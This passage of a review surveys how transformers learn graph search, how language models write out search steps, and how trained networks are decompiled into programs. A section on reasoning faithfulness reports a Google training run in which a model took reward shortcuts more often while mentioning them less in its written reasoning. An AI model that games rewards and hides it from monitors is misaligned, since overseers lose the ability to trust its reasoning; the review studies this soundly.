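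An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch found a working method for branches of up to three steps, and adding layers did not help. OpenAI's GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the task, reached five steps. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, reached seven steps with only a few solved examples in its prompt and its reasoning turned off. Any performance clearly above chance counts as success in these figures.

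The models that Xu and colleagues trained directly on six, seven or eight steps all did no better than guessing, but a model trained on five steps had some success at those lengths. When it failed, it often named a node farther along the correct branch, as though it had traced the route back from the end but stopped too soon. The architecture was therefore capable of some longer searches that direct training failed to teach.

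Saparov and colleagues trained small networks on balanced graphs that mixed short and long searches, and the networks learned to look at least 15 steps ahead. Xu and colleagues attribute this result to the mix of search lengths. Each additional step repeats the same operation, so a network can learn the operation on easy graphs and then extend it to harder ones.

Learning still became harder on larger graphs, and the mixture does not explain why. Those networks had easy cases and practically unlimited balanced data, so poor data is an unlikely cause. Lack of capacity is also unlikely at the graph sizes where some runs succeeded, because the failed runs used the same architecture. At those sizes, the obstacle seems to be that gradient descent often does not find the right weights. Saparov and colleagues tested only small transformers and suggest that much larger ones, a gradual increase in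 difficulty during training, or designs that repeat the same layers might help.

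## Language models that write out their search

A transformer that answers in a single pass has to fit its whole search into a fixed number of layers. A language model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, because it reads those steps as it continues. Researchers have trained models to search this way, using traces from search programs or rewards for correct answers. But the steps a model writes may have little to do with how it reaches its answer.

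### Text as working memory

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It passes the text so far through its layers to choose the next token, adds that token to the text, and starts again. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the tokens as the state of a process that runs over many separate rounds of computation. The model needs to keep only the text from one round to the next, since it can recompute its internal activity from that text.

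The written text stores intermediate results and lets the model perform more steps in sequence. Each token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom one, so a network with 30 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can apply up to 30,000 layers one after another. But with a vocabulary of 50,000, a token holds less than 16 bits, so a long intermediate result takes several tokens. Unlike a Neural Turing Machine, the model cannot overwrite what it has stored and can only add a correction later in the text.

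Depth-first search suits this kind of memory. It follows one branch as far as possible and goes back a step when there is nowhere new to go. Suppose the link between B and D on the seven-station map is closed, and a model has to find a way from A to G. It could write:

1. At A. Unvisited neighbors: B, C. Go to B.
2. At B. Unvisited neighbors: none. Go back to A.
3. At A. Unvisited neighbors: C. Go to C.
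4. At C. Unvisited neighbors: D, E. Go to D.
5. At D. Unvisited neighbors: F. Go to F.
6. At F. Unvisited neighbors: G. Go to G, the destination.

The model backtracks in line 2. In line 3 it must leave out B, which it can do because the earlier lines record that B was visited. The text serves as the list of visited nodes and also shows the way back. The route found, A–C–D–F–G, is one link longer than A–C–E–G because depth-first search stops at the first route that works.

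In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), models solved multiplication and dynamic-programming problems about as well when their written reasoning contained only numbers and symbols as when it also included words. Packing each intermediate number into a single special token improved performance on products of two five-digit numbers but reduced it on dynamic-programming problems with larger numbers.

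### How many layers the search needs

Ma and Sojoudi proved in November 2026 that two layers are enough for depth-first search if the model writes down only the stations it passes through. The model would write the search above as A, B, A, C, D, F, G and have to work out everything else from this list and the map.

In this design, the first layer copies each token to the next position, which joins the two ends of every link and every pair of successive stations in the text. The second layer has two attention heads that score stations. The forward head gives each neighbor of the current station a fixed score, say 2, and subtracts the same amount for each time that neighbor already appears in the text, with a minimum of zero. The backtracking head adds 1 to a station's score each time the search moved from it to the current station, and subtracts 1 each time the search moved from the current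 station to it.

| Text so far | Candidate | Forward head | Backtracking head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, A | B | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| A, B, A | C | 2 | 0 | 2 |

At B, only A has a nonzero score, so the model goes back to A. At A, the scores from going to B and back cancel out, so C has the highest score. The model backtracks only when no unvisited neighbor is left, because the score for moving forward is larger than the score for going back.

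A single layer cannot first join the start of each link to its end, so it has to deliver information about all the links at once to the position where the model chooses its next move. Ma and Sojoudi measured a layer's capacity as the number of heads times the width of each head times the bits per number. On densely linked graphs of *N* nodes, a one-layer model needs a capacity that grows at least as fast as *N*². With two layers, it is enough for the capacity of each to grow as *N* log *N*.

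With more layers, the model can also look ahead. Before each move, it checks whether an unvisited neighbor is close enough to the destination (within one link for three layers, two for four) and goes there if so. If several neighbors qualify, it takes the first in a fixed order. On the map with the closed link, using alphabetical order, this gives:

| Layers | Text written | Links in the route |
|---|---|---|
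| 2 | A, B, A, C, D, F, G | 4 |
| 3 | A, B, A, C, E, G | 3 |
| 4 | A, C, D, F, G | 4 |

The four-layer model avoids the dead end at B. But at C, it detects that both D and E are within two links of G and takes D, because the rule doesn't compare their distances. More look-ahead therefore doesn't guarantee a shorter route.

Ma and Sojoudi also proved that gradient descent, idealized as taking infinitely small steps, can find the two-layer method. In their proof, the model trains on traces from one small graph, repeated with the nodes renamed in every possible way, and its error shrinks toward zero on every graph with the same number of nodes. In an experiment with 16 nodes, the model eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test situations from 300 random graphs.

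The proof covers only the training of the weights that determine where the two heads attend. The researchers fixed the first layer and part of the second by hand. They also had to choose the starting values of the trained weights carefully, because the backtracking head may never become active if these weights all start out equal. The theorem does not cover graphs with more nodes than the training graphs.

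### Learning from a good search program

In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) at Meta trained transformers on records of actual searches. The models learned to write out runs of A*, a search algorithm that favors paths with a low estimated total length. When A* finds a new square in a maze, the record gets a line such as "create 0 1 c1 c2", which means that the square is at coordinates (0, 1), 1 step from the start and an estimated 2 steps from the goal. A "close" line is added when A* continues the search from that square, and the record ends with the finished route.

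In one maze experiment, A* always broke ties the same way, so each maze had exactly one correct trace. The networks trained on traces reproduced it exactly in over 90 percent of the test mazes, although the traces were thousands of tokens long. For comparison, the researchers trained other networks on the routes alone. These did much worse than the trace-trained networks with 100,000 training examples or fewer, and in further tests their accuracy dropped faster as the mazes grew.

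The researchers then tried to make the search shorter. They retrained a small network on Sokoban traces in which A* broke ties at random, so that the network would write different searches for the same puzzle. The network wrote 32 attempts at each training puzzle, and the shortest attempt that ended in an optimal solution replaced the original trace if it was shorter. After three rounds of training on the shortened traces, the network, now called Searchformer, used 26.8 percent fewer search steps than A* on the test puzzles it solved optimally.

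| Training | Weights | Puzzles solved | Solved in the fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| A* traces | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Searchformer, three rounds | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Solutions only | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

With only 200 test puzzles, the last two rows are within each other's margins of error. A network almost 17 times larger could therefore perform about as well without the traces.

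Fewer steps do not mean less computation, because each token Searchformer writes requires a pass through a network with 45 million weights, while A* needs only a few operations per step. The A* program was also fairly easy to beat, because it estimated the remaining distance by adding up each box's distance to its nearest target, ignoring walls. A better estimate would have shortened its search too. A* guarantees a shortest solution as long as its estimates are never too high, whereas Searchformer missed the shortest solution in about 6 percent of the puzzles. The experiment doesn't show what rule the network uses to skip positions.

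### Learning from poor searches

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, deliberately used imperfect search programs to generate training data. Their task was Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 74, 24, 36 and 44 can reach 18 with 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. The researchers wrote 12 depth-first and breadth-first search strategies, which used two simple heuristics to decide which combinations to pursue. Only 57 percent of the 500,000 training searches reached the target.

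A transformer with 250 million weights learned to write such searches, including dead ends. A second transformer, with the same design and number of training steps, learned only from correct solutions, one for each of the 500,000 problems. The first solved 51.27 percent of new problems and the second 25.73 percent, so training on the mistakes helped more than training on additional correct answers. The first model made about two arithmetic errors per search on average and solved slightly fewer problems than the hand-written strategies did. The states it visited overlapped most with those of a depth-first strategy, at 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it did not closely follow any one of the strategies.

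Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further, either on its own successful searches or by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct, short searches. Each method raised its accuracy by about 5 or 6 percentage points. The improved models solved about 36 percent of a set of training problems on which the original search had failed, and about 4 percent of the problems that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

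The 4 percent is evidence that the model went beyond the 12 strategies it learned from, but those strategies failed because their heuristics discarded promising branches. With four numbers, there are 6 possible pairs at the first step, 3 at the second and 1 at the third, and 4 operations for each pair, which gives 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 sequences. A program that tried every one would solve every solvable problem almost instantly.

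The written search is also much longer than the solution. Games with five numbers can require 60,000 tokens, far more than the 4,096 that this model could handle. A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), makes more use of failed searches by inserting the next correct step and letting the model continue from there. The model then learns to reach the solution from the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

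### Rewarding only the answer

Problems stated in ordinary language seldom have a search program to supply traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed how far a model could get without them. The Chinese company DeepSeek took DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that had only learned to predict text, and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that this first version, R1-Zero, had no human-written reasoning to imitate. Simple rules rewarded correct answers and the required format.

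For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and training compares each answer's reward *r* with those of the rest of the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and correct answers earn 1 while wrong ones earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training makes all the tokens in an answer more likely when its number is positive and less likely when it is negative. If checking a result or abandoning a dead end occurs more often in correct answers, these habits become more common, although no rule rewards them directly.

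During training, R1-Zero's reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model increasingly went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches, and its score on a high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 percent to over 70 percent. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore began training the final R1 model with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language, which partly explains R1's readable style.

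DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the programmed loop that Leela uses in chess. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, but a text can continue in vastly more ways. DeepSeek limited the number of branches, but this left the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The loop also needs a network that can judge unfinished reasoning, which DeepSeek found hard to train. DeepSeek concluded that tree search might help a trained model find answers, but could not get it to improve the model over repeated rounds of training, as it does in chess.

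The formula may explain why the starting model matters. If none of the 16 answers is correct, every *A*ᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Reward can therefore strengthen a habit only if the habit sometimes appears in a correct answer. In 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote the kind of self-corrections that had seemed to emerge in R1-Zero.

The same year, Kanishk Gandhi and others tested how a model's existing behavior affects its improvement in training. They rewarded two small models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, for solving Countdown. Qwen, which already checked its work and backtracked, improved far more. Llama caught up when they trained it beforehand on examples of checking and backtracking, even if the examples ended in wrong answers.

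Training on rewards may thus have made R1-Zero use existing behaviors more often and at greater length. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University similarly found that models trained on rewards solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when both were given enough attempts.

Reward training can still add an ability under some conditions. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used synthetic problems, so the researchers knew exactly what the models had seen before. Reward training improved results even when the models had 128 attempts per problem, but only if earlier training had left room for improvement and the new problems were just beyond what the models could reliably do. Under those conditions, a model can combine familiar steps into longer solutions than it could produce before.

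### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Searchformer's traces look like a search, and R1's reasoning often does too. But a reward for the answer doesn't measure whether the steps before it are valid. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University studied this with mazes, where a program can check every step. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers with half a billion weights from scratch on A* traces for mazes of 30 by 30 squares.

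Even the models trained only on correct traces often wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct route. This alone is weak evidence that they ignored the trace, because one misplaced step among thousands can break the rules of A* without affecting the route.

The researchers therefore also trained models on swapped traces, pairing each maze with a trace from a different one. These models found routes about as well as those trained on correct traces, and did better on kinds of maze that had not appeared in training. Both groups clearly outperformed models trained on routes alone. Reinforcement learning then made the routes more accurate, but it did not make the traces more valid and in some cases made them less valid. The length of a trace also depended little on how much search the maze required.

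A swapped trace cannot contain useful intermediate results for the maze, so its benefit must come from something else. The extra tokens may let the network do more computation. In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers that used rows of meaningless dots to solve problems they could not solve without the dots. Dots let a network do more computation in parallel, but because they are always the same, they cannot carry a result back to the first layer. The models in the maze experiments may have found the route inside their layers, or while writing the route itself, since they can reread that text too.

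The swapped traces therefore show that a model can benefit from written steps without using their apparent meaning, but not that models never use it. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, researchers changed a number in the middle of a model's reasoning, and the later steps and final answer usually changed to match. On those problems, the model was computing with the numbers it had written. The equivalent test for a maze would be to change one "close" line in an A* trace and check whether the route changes.

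No program can check each step of reasoning written in ordinary language. *Position* (2025), also from Kambhampati's group, warns against treating phrases such as "aha" as signs of insight, and adds that some commercial models show users only a summary of the reasoning. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini models are generally better at this than OpenAI's.

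Training can also make what a model writes differ from what it does. Google described an example in October 2026, in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended) had accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

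| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the silence in the other run. The model could take a shortcut without writing about it, so its silence was not evidence that it had stopped taking them. Google gives this result as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

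Some newer models may need less text for the same amount of computation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets part of its reasoning happen outside the usual written sequence. A model that runs the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token can carry out more sequential steps without recording them as text.

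## Turning a trained network back into code

A model's weights determine everything it computes, whatever steps it writes out. Decompilation means translating those weights into a readable program that behaves the same way. Researchers first did this by hand for very small networks, and newer methods automate much of the work.

### Addition on a circle

The best-known reconstruction is of a network that does modular addition, the clock arithmetic in which 2 + 4 makes 1 on a five-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add on a 113-hour clock, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. They worked out from the weights that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation.

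On a five-hour clock, each hour is a turn of 72°. The number 2 is therefore at 144° and 4 is at 288°. Together they make 432°, which is a full turn plus 72°, the position of 1. The network stores each number *n* as two coordinates, cos(*wn*) and sin(*wn*), where *w* is the angle of one hour. It combines the coordinates of *a* and *b* using two identities from trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

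sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For 2 and 4, the results are 0.31 and 0.95, the cosine and sine of 72°. The network then gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

A single circle separates the answers poorly when there are many hours. With 113, the second-best answer scores 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles, on which an hour is a turn of a different size, and adds up their scores. A second circle for the five-hour clock could use turns of 144°:

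| Answer to 2 + 4 | Score with turns of 72° | Score with turns of 144° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The trained network relied on five circles, with turns of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 1/113 of a full rotation.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. The weights that produce the scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each circle. The predicted formula explains 95 percent of the variation in the scores. The researchers also replaced the output of 433 of the network's 512 neurons (units that each compute one number) with values from simple formulas, and the accuracy did not change. Finally, removing any one of the five circles from the scores raised the error considerably, while removing everything except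 the five circles lowered it by 70 percent, apparently because the removed parts were noise.

The reconstruction also clarified how the network learned. It memorized the training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, the circles formed, but the network still did poorly on new pairs. Its accuracy on them jumped only when weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, removed the memorized answers. A sudden improvement on new inputs, called grokking, can therefore come well after the algorithm has formed.

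### The clock and the pizza

Similar networks may use a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add on a 59-hour clock. They used the name "Clock" for the method described above, which has to multiply coordinates. Attention makes this multiplication possible. When they fixed the attention in one version of the network so that it always treated both numbers equally, that version still learned to add, using a method they called the "Pizza".

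The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On the five-hour clock, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies at 216°. Doubling this angle gives 432°, which is the same as 72°, again the position of 1. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, so the network only has to identify the line, like finding a slice of a pizza. It can do this using absolute values, without multiplying the inputs.

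The two methods give different scores. In the Pizza, the Clock's score shrinks by a factor that depends on how far apart the numbers are:

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

On the circle with turns of 72°, the factor is 1 for 3 + 3 but only 0.31 for 2 + 4, although both sums equal 1 modulo 5. If two numbers are exactly opposite each other, their midpoint is the center and the factor is zero, so the network needs other circles for those pairs. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75 percent. That network answered 32.8 percent of the problems correctly with one circle and 91.4 percent with three.

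Many networks did neither. Among one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34 percent arranged the numbers in circles by the researchers' strict measure. For deeper networks, the share was 12 percent or less.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms. They downloaded a published network of each kind and examined together all the neurons belonging to one circle. In both networks, the first layer of neurons arranged the pairs of numbers in the same disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. The researchers conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise in normal training, and that later layers turn the disc into the circle of answers.

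*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses the Chinese remainder theorem to describe what the two networks share. By this theorem, you can identify a whole number from 0 to 14 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. Similarly, each circle favors a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and only the correct answer belongs to every set. In one Pizza network, for example, the neurons for one circle respond to numbers about four apart.

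Both sides find circles and added scores, but they disagree about how these networks combine the two inputs. Whether two networks run "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail the description includes, as it does for two programs that sort a list in slightly different ways.

The analyst's choice of mathematics can also make a readable method look unreadable. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to their use of an analysis designed for addition. On a five-hour clock, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³. Multiplying 4 by 3 therefore amounts to adding their exponents, 2 and 3, on a four-hour clock. The sum is 1, and 2¹ is 2, the correct answer. When the numbers were ordered by exponent, the analysis showed that a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication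 on a 113-hour clock used a few clear frequencies, as networks trained on addition do.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

These networks learned a single operation on a fixed set of numbers. A language model learns arithmetic along with everything else, and its method can be much less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four language models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, on short problems such as 226 − 68. They used activation patching, as in the chess experiments, to find which parts of the model affected the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each of 16 layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each operation.

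Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One becomes active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or falls within a certain range. No single neuron determines the answer. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 160, and a third those that end in 8. All three raise the score of only one number, 158, which is the correct answer.

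Using a list of such patterns, the researchers classified 91 percent of the important neurons. They switched off one type of neuron at a time. Accuracy, initially 95 percent, fell by an average of 29 points on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. It fell further when they chose the neurons to match each problem. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero, even at early stages of training.

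Nikankin and colleagues call this method a "bag of heuristics". Like the adding network, it combines partial hints until one answer stands out. But the adding network's circles follow one formula for every pair of numbers, while the heuristics have gaps. For example, a neuron for even numbers may stay inactive for some of them. Problems that the model got wrong still had plenty of matching neurons, but these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

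How a model receives numbers may partly explain this. Llama3-8B treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits that column addition requires. The researchers note that models that read one digit at a time might learn something else. They also defined the patterns themselves and counted a neuron as a match if it overlapped with a pattern by about 60 percent. Still, a program that faithfully described this model's subtraction would need thousands of rules with exceptions, so it would be long and hard to check.

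### An exact translation, then pruning

Reconstructing even the adding network took a lot of manual work. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, automated most of the process for small transformers. RASP is a programming language with operations that correspond to those of a transformer. In the researchers' version, a program starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position's number. It then uses four main operations:

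- **Select** scores how well each earlier position matches the current one.
- **Aggregate** uses these scores to average the information at those positions, as attention does.
- **Element-wise operations** transform the information at each position separately.
- **Project** turns the result into scores for the next token.

The first step rewrites the whole transformer in this language. Information can take many paths through the network, passing through some attention heads and skipping others, and every path gets its own variable. The translation is exact if fixed linear steps can replace the network's normalization steps, which rescale its activity. But the number of lines in the program grows exponentially with the number of layers. The program for one network with four layers and four heads per layer, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, had 16,201,616 lines.

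The second step removes unnecessary connections by attaching an adjustable gate to each one and training the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the output the same. In practice, the method first prunes whole groups of lines of the program, so it never has to write out the full program. It then tries to replace the remaining tables of numbers with standard operations from a library, such as "the two tokens are equal".

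The program for finding the most frequent character in a string shrank to three lines. They calculate each character's share of the string, use the shares as scores and output the character with the highest score. The program from a one-layer network for the same task shrank from 56 lines to an equivalent three.

### Copying and sorting

One of the extracted programs copies a string in which no letter occurs twice. Its first operation labels every token with the token before it. The second finds the position whose label matches the current token and retrieves the token stored there. The retrieved token becomes the output. For the string C, A, B, the program works like this:

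| Current token | What the program looks for | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after the string | The token after the start marker | C |
| C | The token after C | A |
| A | The token after A | B |
| B | A letter after B, but there is none | End marker |

The program always gives the end marker a small score, so the marker is chosen in the last row, where no letter scores higher. The Neural Turing Machine copied by moving to the next row of its memory, but this transformer finds the next letter by its content. The method would fail on C, A, C, B, because both A and B come after a C. For strings that repeat letters but not pairs of letters, the researchers extracted other programs, including one that keeps track of three letters in a row.

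Another program sorts numbers. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, it first outputs the smallest number, 4. At each later step, attention gives more weight to numbers slightly larger than the current one, so at 4 it gives the most weight to 9. An element-wise operation then keeps only the number with the most weight. No number is larger than 15, so at 15 attention spreads evenly over the whole list, which the same operation turns into the end marker. The method is similar to selection sort, but it works only on lists without repeated numbers because each output must be larger than the last.

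A third program checks brackets nested up to four deep. It calculates the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker in the text so far. The start marker occurs only once, so its share works as a unit for counting. After "(()", the shares are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4, so opening brackets lead by one unit. The program allows another opening bracket because the lead is below four. It also allows a closing bracket, but it doesn't allow the text to end until the shares of opening and closing brackets are equal.

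### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the network's answer at every relevant position for at least 90 percent of the inputs.

| Kind of task | Correct on longer inputs? | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Yes | 8 | 8 |
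| Algorithms | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, such as correctly nested brackets. The results support the idea that transformers handle longer inputs when they have learned a short program. However, part of the pattern comes from the test itself. The program had to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens. Networks that had not generalized made mistakes on the longer inputs, and a short program is unlikely to reproduce irregular mistakes. When the researchers compared program and network only on lengths used in training, they could also decompile some of the networks that had not generalized, but not others.

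Five networks generalized but could not be decompiled, so a failed decompilation does not rule out a simple algorithm. The method worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed for a depth of 3, because fixed linear steps could not replace that network's normalization. An algorithm may also be simple but have no short program in the chosen language, as with multiplication.

A program that meets the 90 percent threshold may disagree with the network on one input in ten. The networks were also small, and each had learned a single task. The researchers doubt that a whole language model could be turned into a short RASP program, because its training data is so varied, although parts of it might be. Language models do contain attention heads that continue a repeated sequence the same way the copying program does.

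### Networks built to be readable

Another approach is to look for networks whose internal activity already resembles a program's variables. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) started with recurrent networks. Their system, MIPS, translates a trained network's internal state into whole numbers, which turns the network into a finite state machine, a table that gives the next state for each state and input. MIPS then searches for a formula that reproduces the table and writes that formula as Python code.

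For the odd-or-even task, the table has two states, *s* = 0 for even and *s* = 1 for odd. One formula replaces the weights. If the next symbol is *x*, the new state is the remainder of *s* + *x* after division by 2.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs directly, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. MIPS doesn't learn from programs written by people, so it could in principle find a method that nobody has published. Its main limitation is the conversion to whole numbers, which doesn't suit calculations with continuous quantities.

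*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to transformers by changing the architecture. An ordinary transformer adds together the results of all its parts, so many pieces of information overlap in the same numbers. The Discrete Transformer stores each result as a separate number. Each attention head must copy one number from one position, and each small sub-network usually combines only two numbers. The choice of inputs starts out blurred so that gradient descent can adjust it, then gradually sharpens during training until each head and sub-network has definite inputs.

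A program then tests whether each attention head always looks back a fixed number of positions or picks the largest or smallest recent value. For the sub-networks, an evolutionary search looks for formulas that match their inputs and outputs. For example, if the task is to tell whether the last two bits differ, a head can fetch the previous bit *y*, and a sub-network can combine it with the current bit *x* using a formula such as |*x* − *y*|. The system works backward from the output to assemble these pieces into Python code.

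The Discrete Transformer performed about as well as MIPS on the tasks that both can handle, and it also works with continuous quantities. But its constraints remove much of what makes transformers flexible, including attention that blends many positions and large layers that combine many numbers at once. Researchers also cannot use it to explain an existing model, because they have to train a new network in its place. By changing the constraints, Zhang and colleagues could steer the network toward different programs that solve the same task, so the extracted program partly reflects the designers' choices.

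### Weights written by a language model

Decompilation is far easier when the weights began as a program. In 2023, David Lindner and others built Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of small networks in one reply, without running any code. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) describes a three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute that repeated and extended the MIT experiments.

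One of the tasks was a small version of the video game Breakout, in which a paddle keeps a ball in play to break bricks. Astra received the game's rules and source code. Three networks that it wrote for the Turing researchers scored 514, 550 and 307, and the one in the original report scored 517. The MIT researchers trained a network of the same design by reinforcement learning, and it scored only 25. Their training settings were probably poor, since other researchers have trained networks that score far higher on a version of the game.

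Astra was not recalling a network from its training data. The Turing researchers also invented a mirrored and an upside-down version of the game and asked Astra for networks to play them. These networks averaged 515, while the network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either version.

Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's Breakout network are nonzero. The researchers gave the weights to two language models, Astra itself and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to translate them into Python. They let the models analyze the weights with code but told them not to run the network or simulate the game. Both models finished within about six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

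The two models also agreed on how the network works. Two units track the ball's direction, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer then moves the paddle toward that column. The network ignores the bricks. In another test, the models were told nothing about the game and still produced programs that matched the network.

The networks Astra wrote did much worse on handwritten digits. The researchers asked it for a network that recognizes digits but gave it no images. Three attempts averaged 49.6 percent correct, while a network of the same design trained on 60,000 images reached 96.7 percent. Even a program that compares each image with the average image of each digit reached 82.0 percent. Astra wrote detectors for strokes, loops and regions of ink, which recognized most zeros and ones but only about a fifth of the nines. Nobody has a short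 rule for what counts as a nine in every handwriting, as people do for where a ball will land.

Astra's Breakout networks also scored lower than the Python programs it wrote for the same game, so ordinary code is still the better choice for tasks with clear rules.

### Why written weights are easier to read

The numbers in written and trained networks look very different:

| Breakout network | Weights in use | Median size | Largest |
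|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | Nearly all | 0.08 | Below 9 |

In a hand-engineered network, most weights are zero, so a reader can ignore those connections. The remaining weights are so large that many units act as switches. For example, an input of 1 arriving through a weight of 500 can turn a unit fully on, which a program can express as an "if" statement. In a trained network, hundreds of small weights may each shift a unit's value only slightly.

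It also matters that Astra decided what each unit should do before choosing its weights. Gradient descent keeps any change that reduces the error, whether or not it gives a unit a purpose people can name. A trained network may therefore split one operation among many units, as the language models did with subtraction, or use one unit for several operations. Even the readable kernels of the Sokoban network are averages over many imperfect copies.

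When the Turing researchers trained networks on new games and showed Astra the weights, it recovered much less than a program. In one game, the agent walks to moles that appear in nine holes and hits them by choosing to do nothing. Astra located the holes and recognized the game as Whac-A-Mole, but it thought the agent hit a mole by stepping on it. Much of what it recovered was visible in a simple map of the first layer's weights. The comparison with decompilation is inexact because here Astra had to read the weights without tools.

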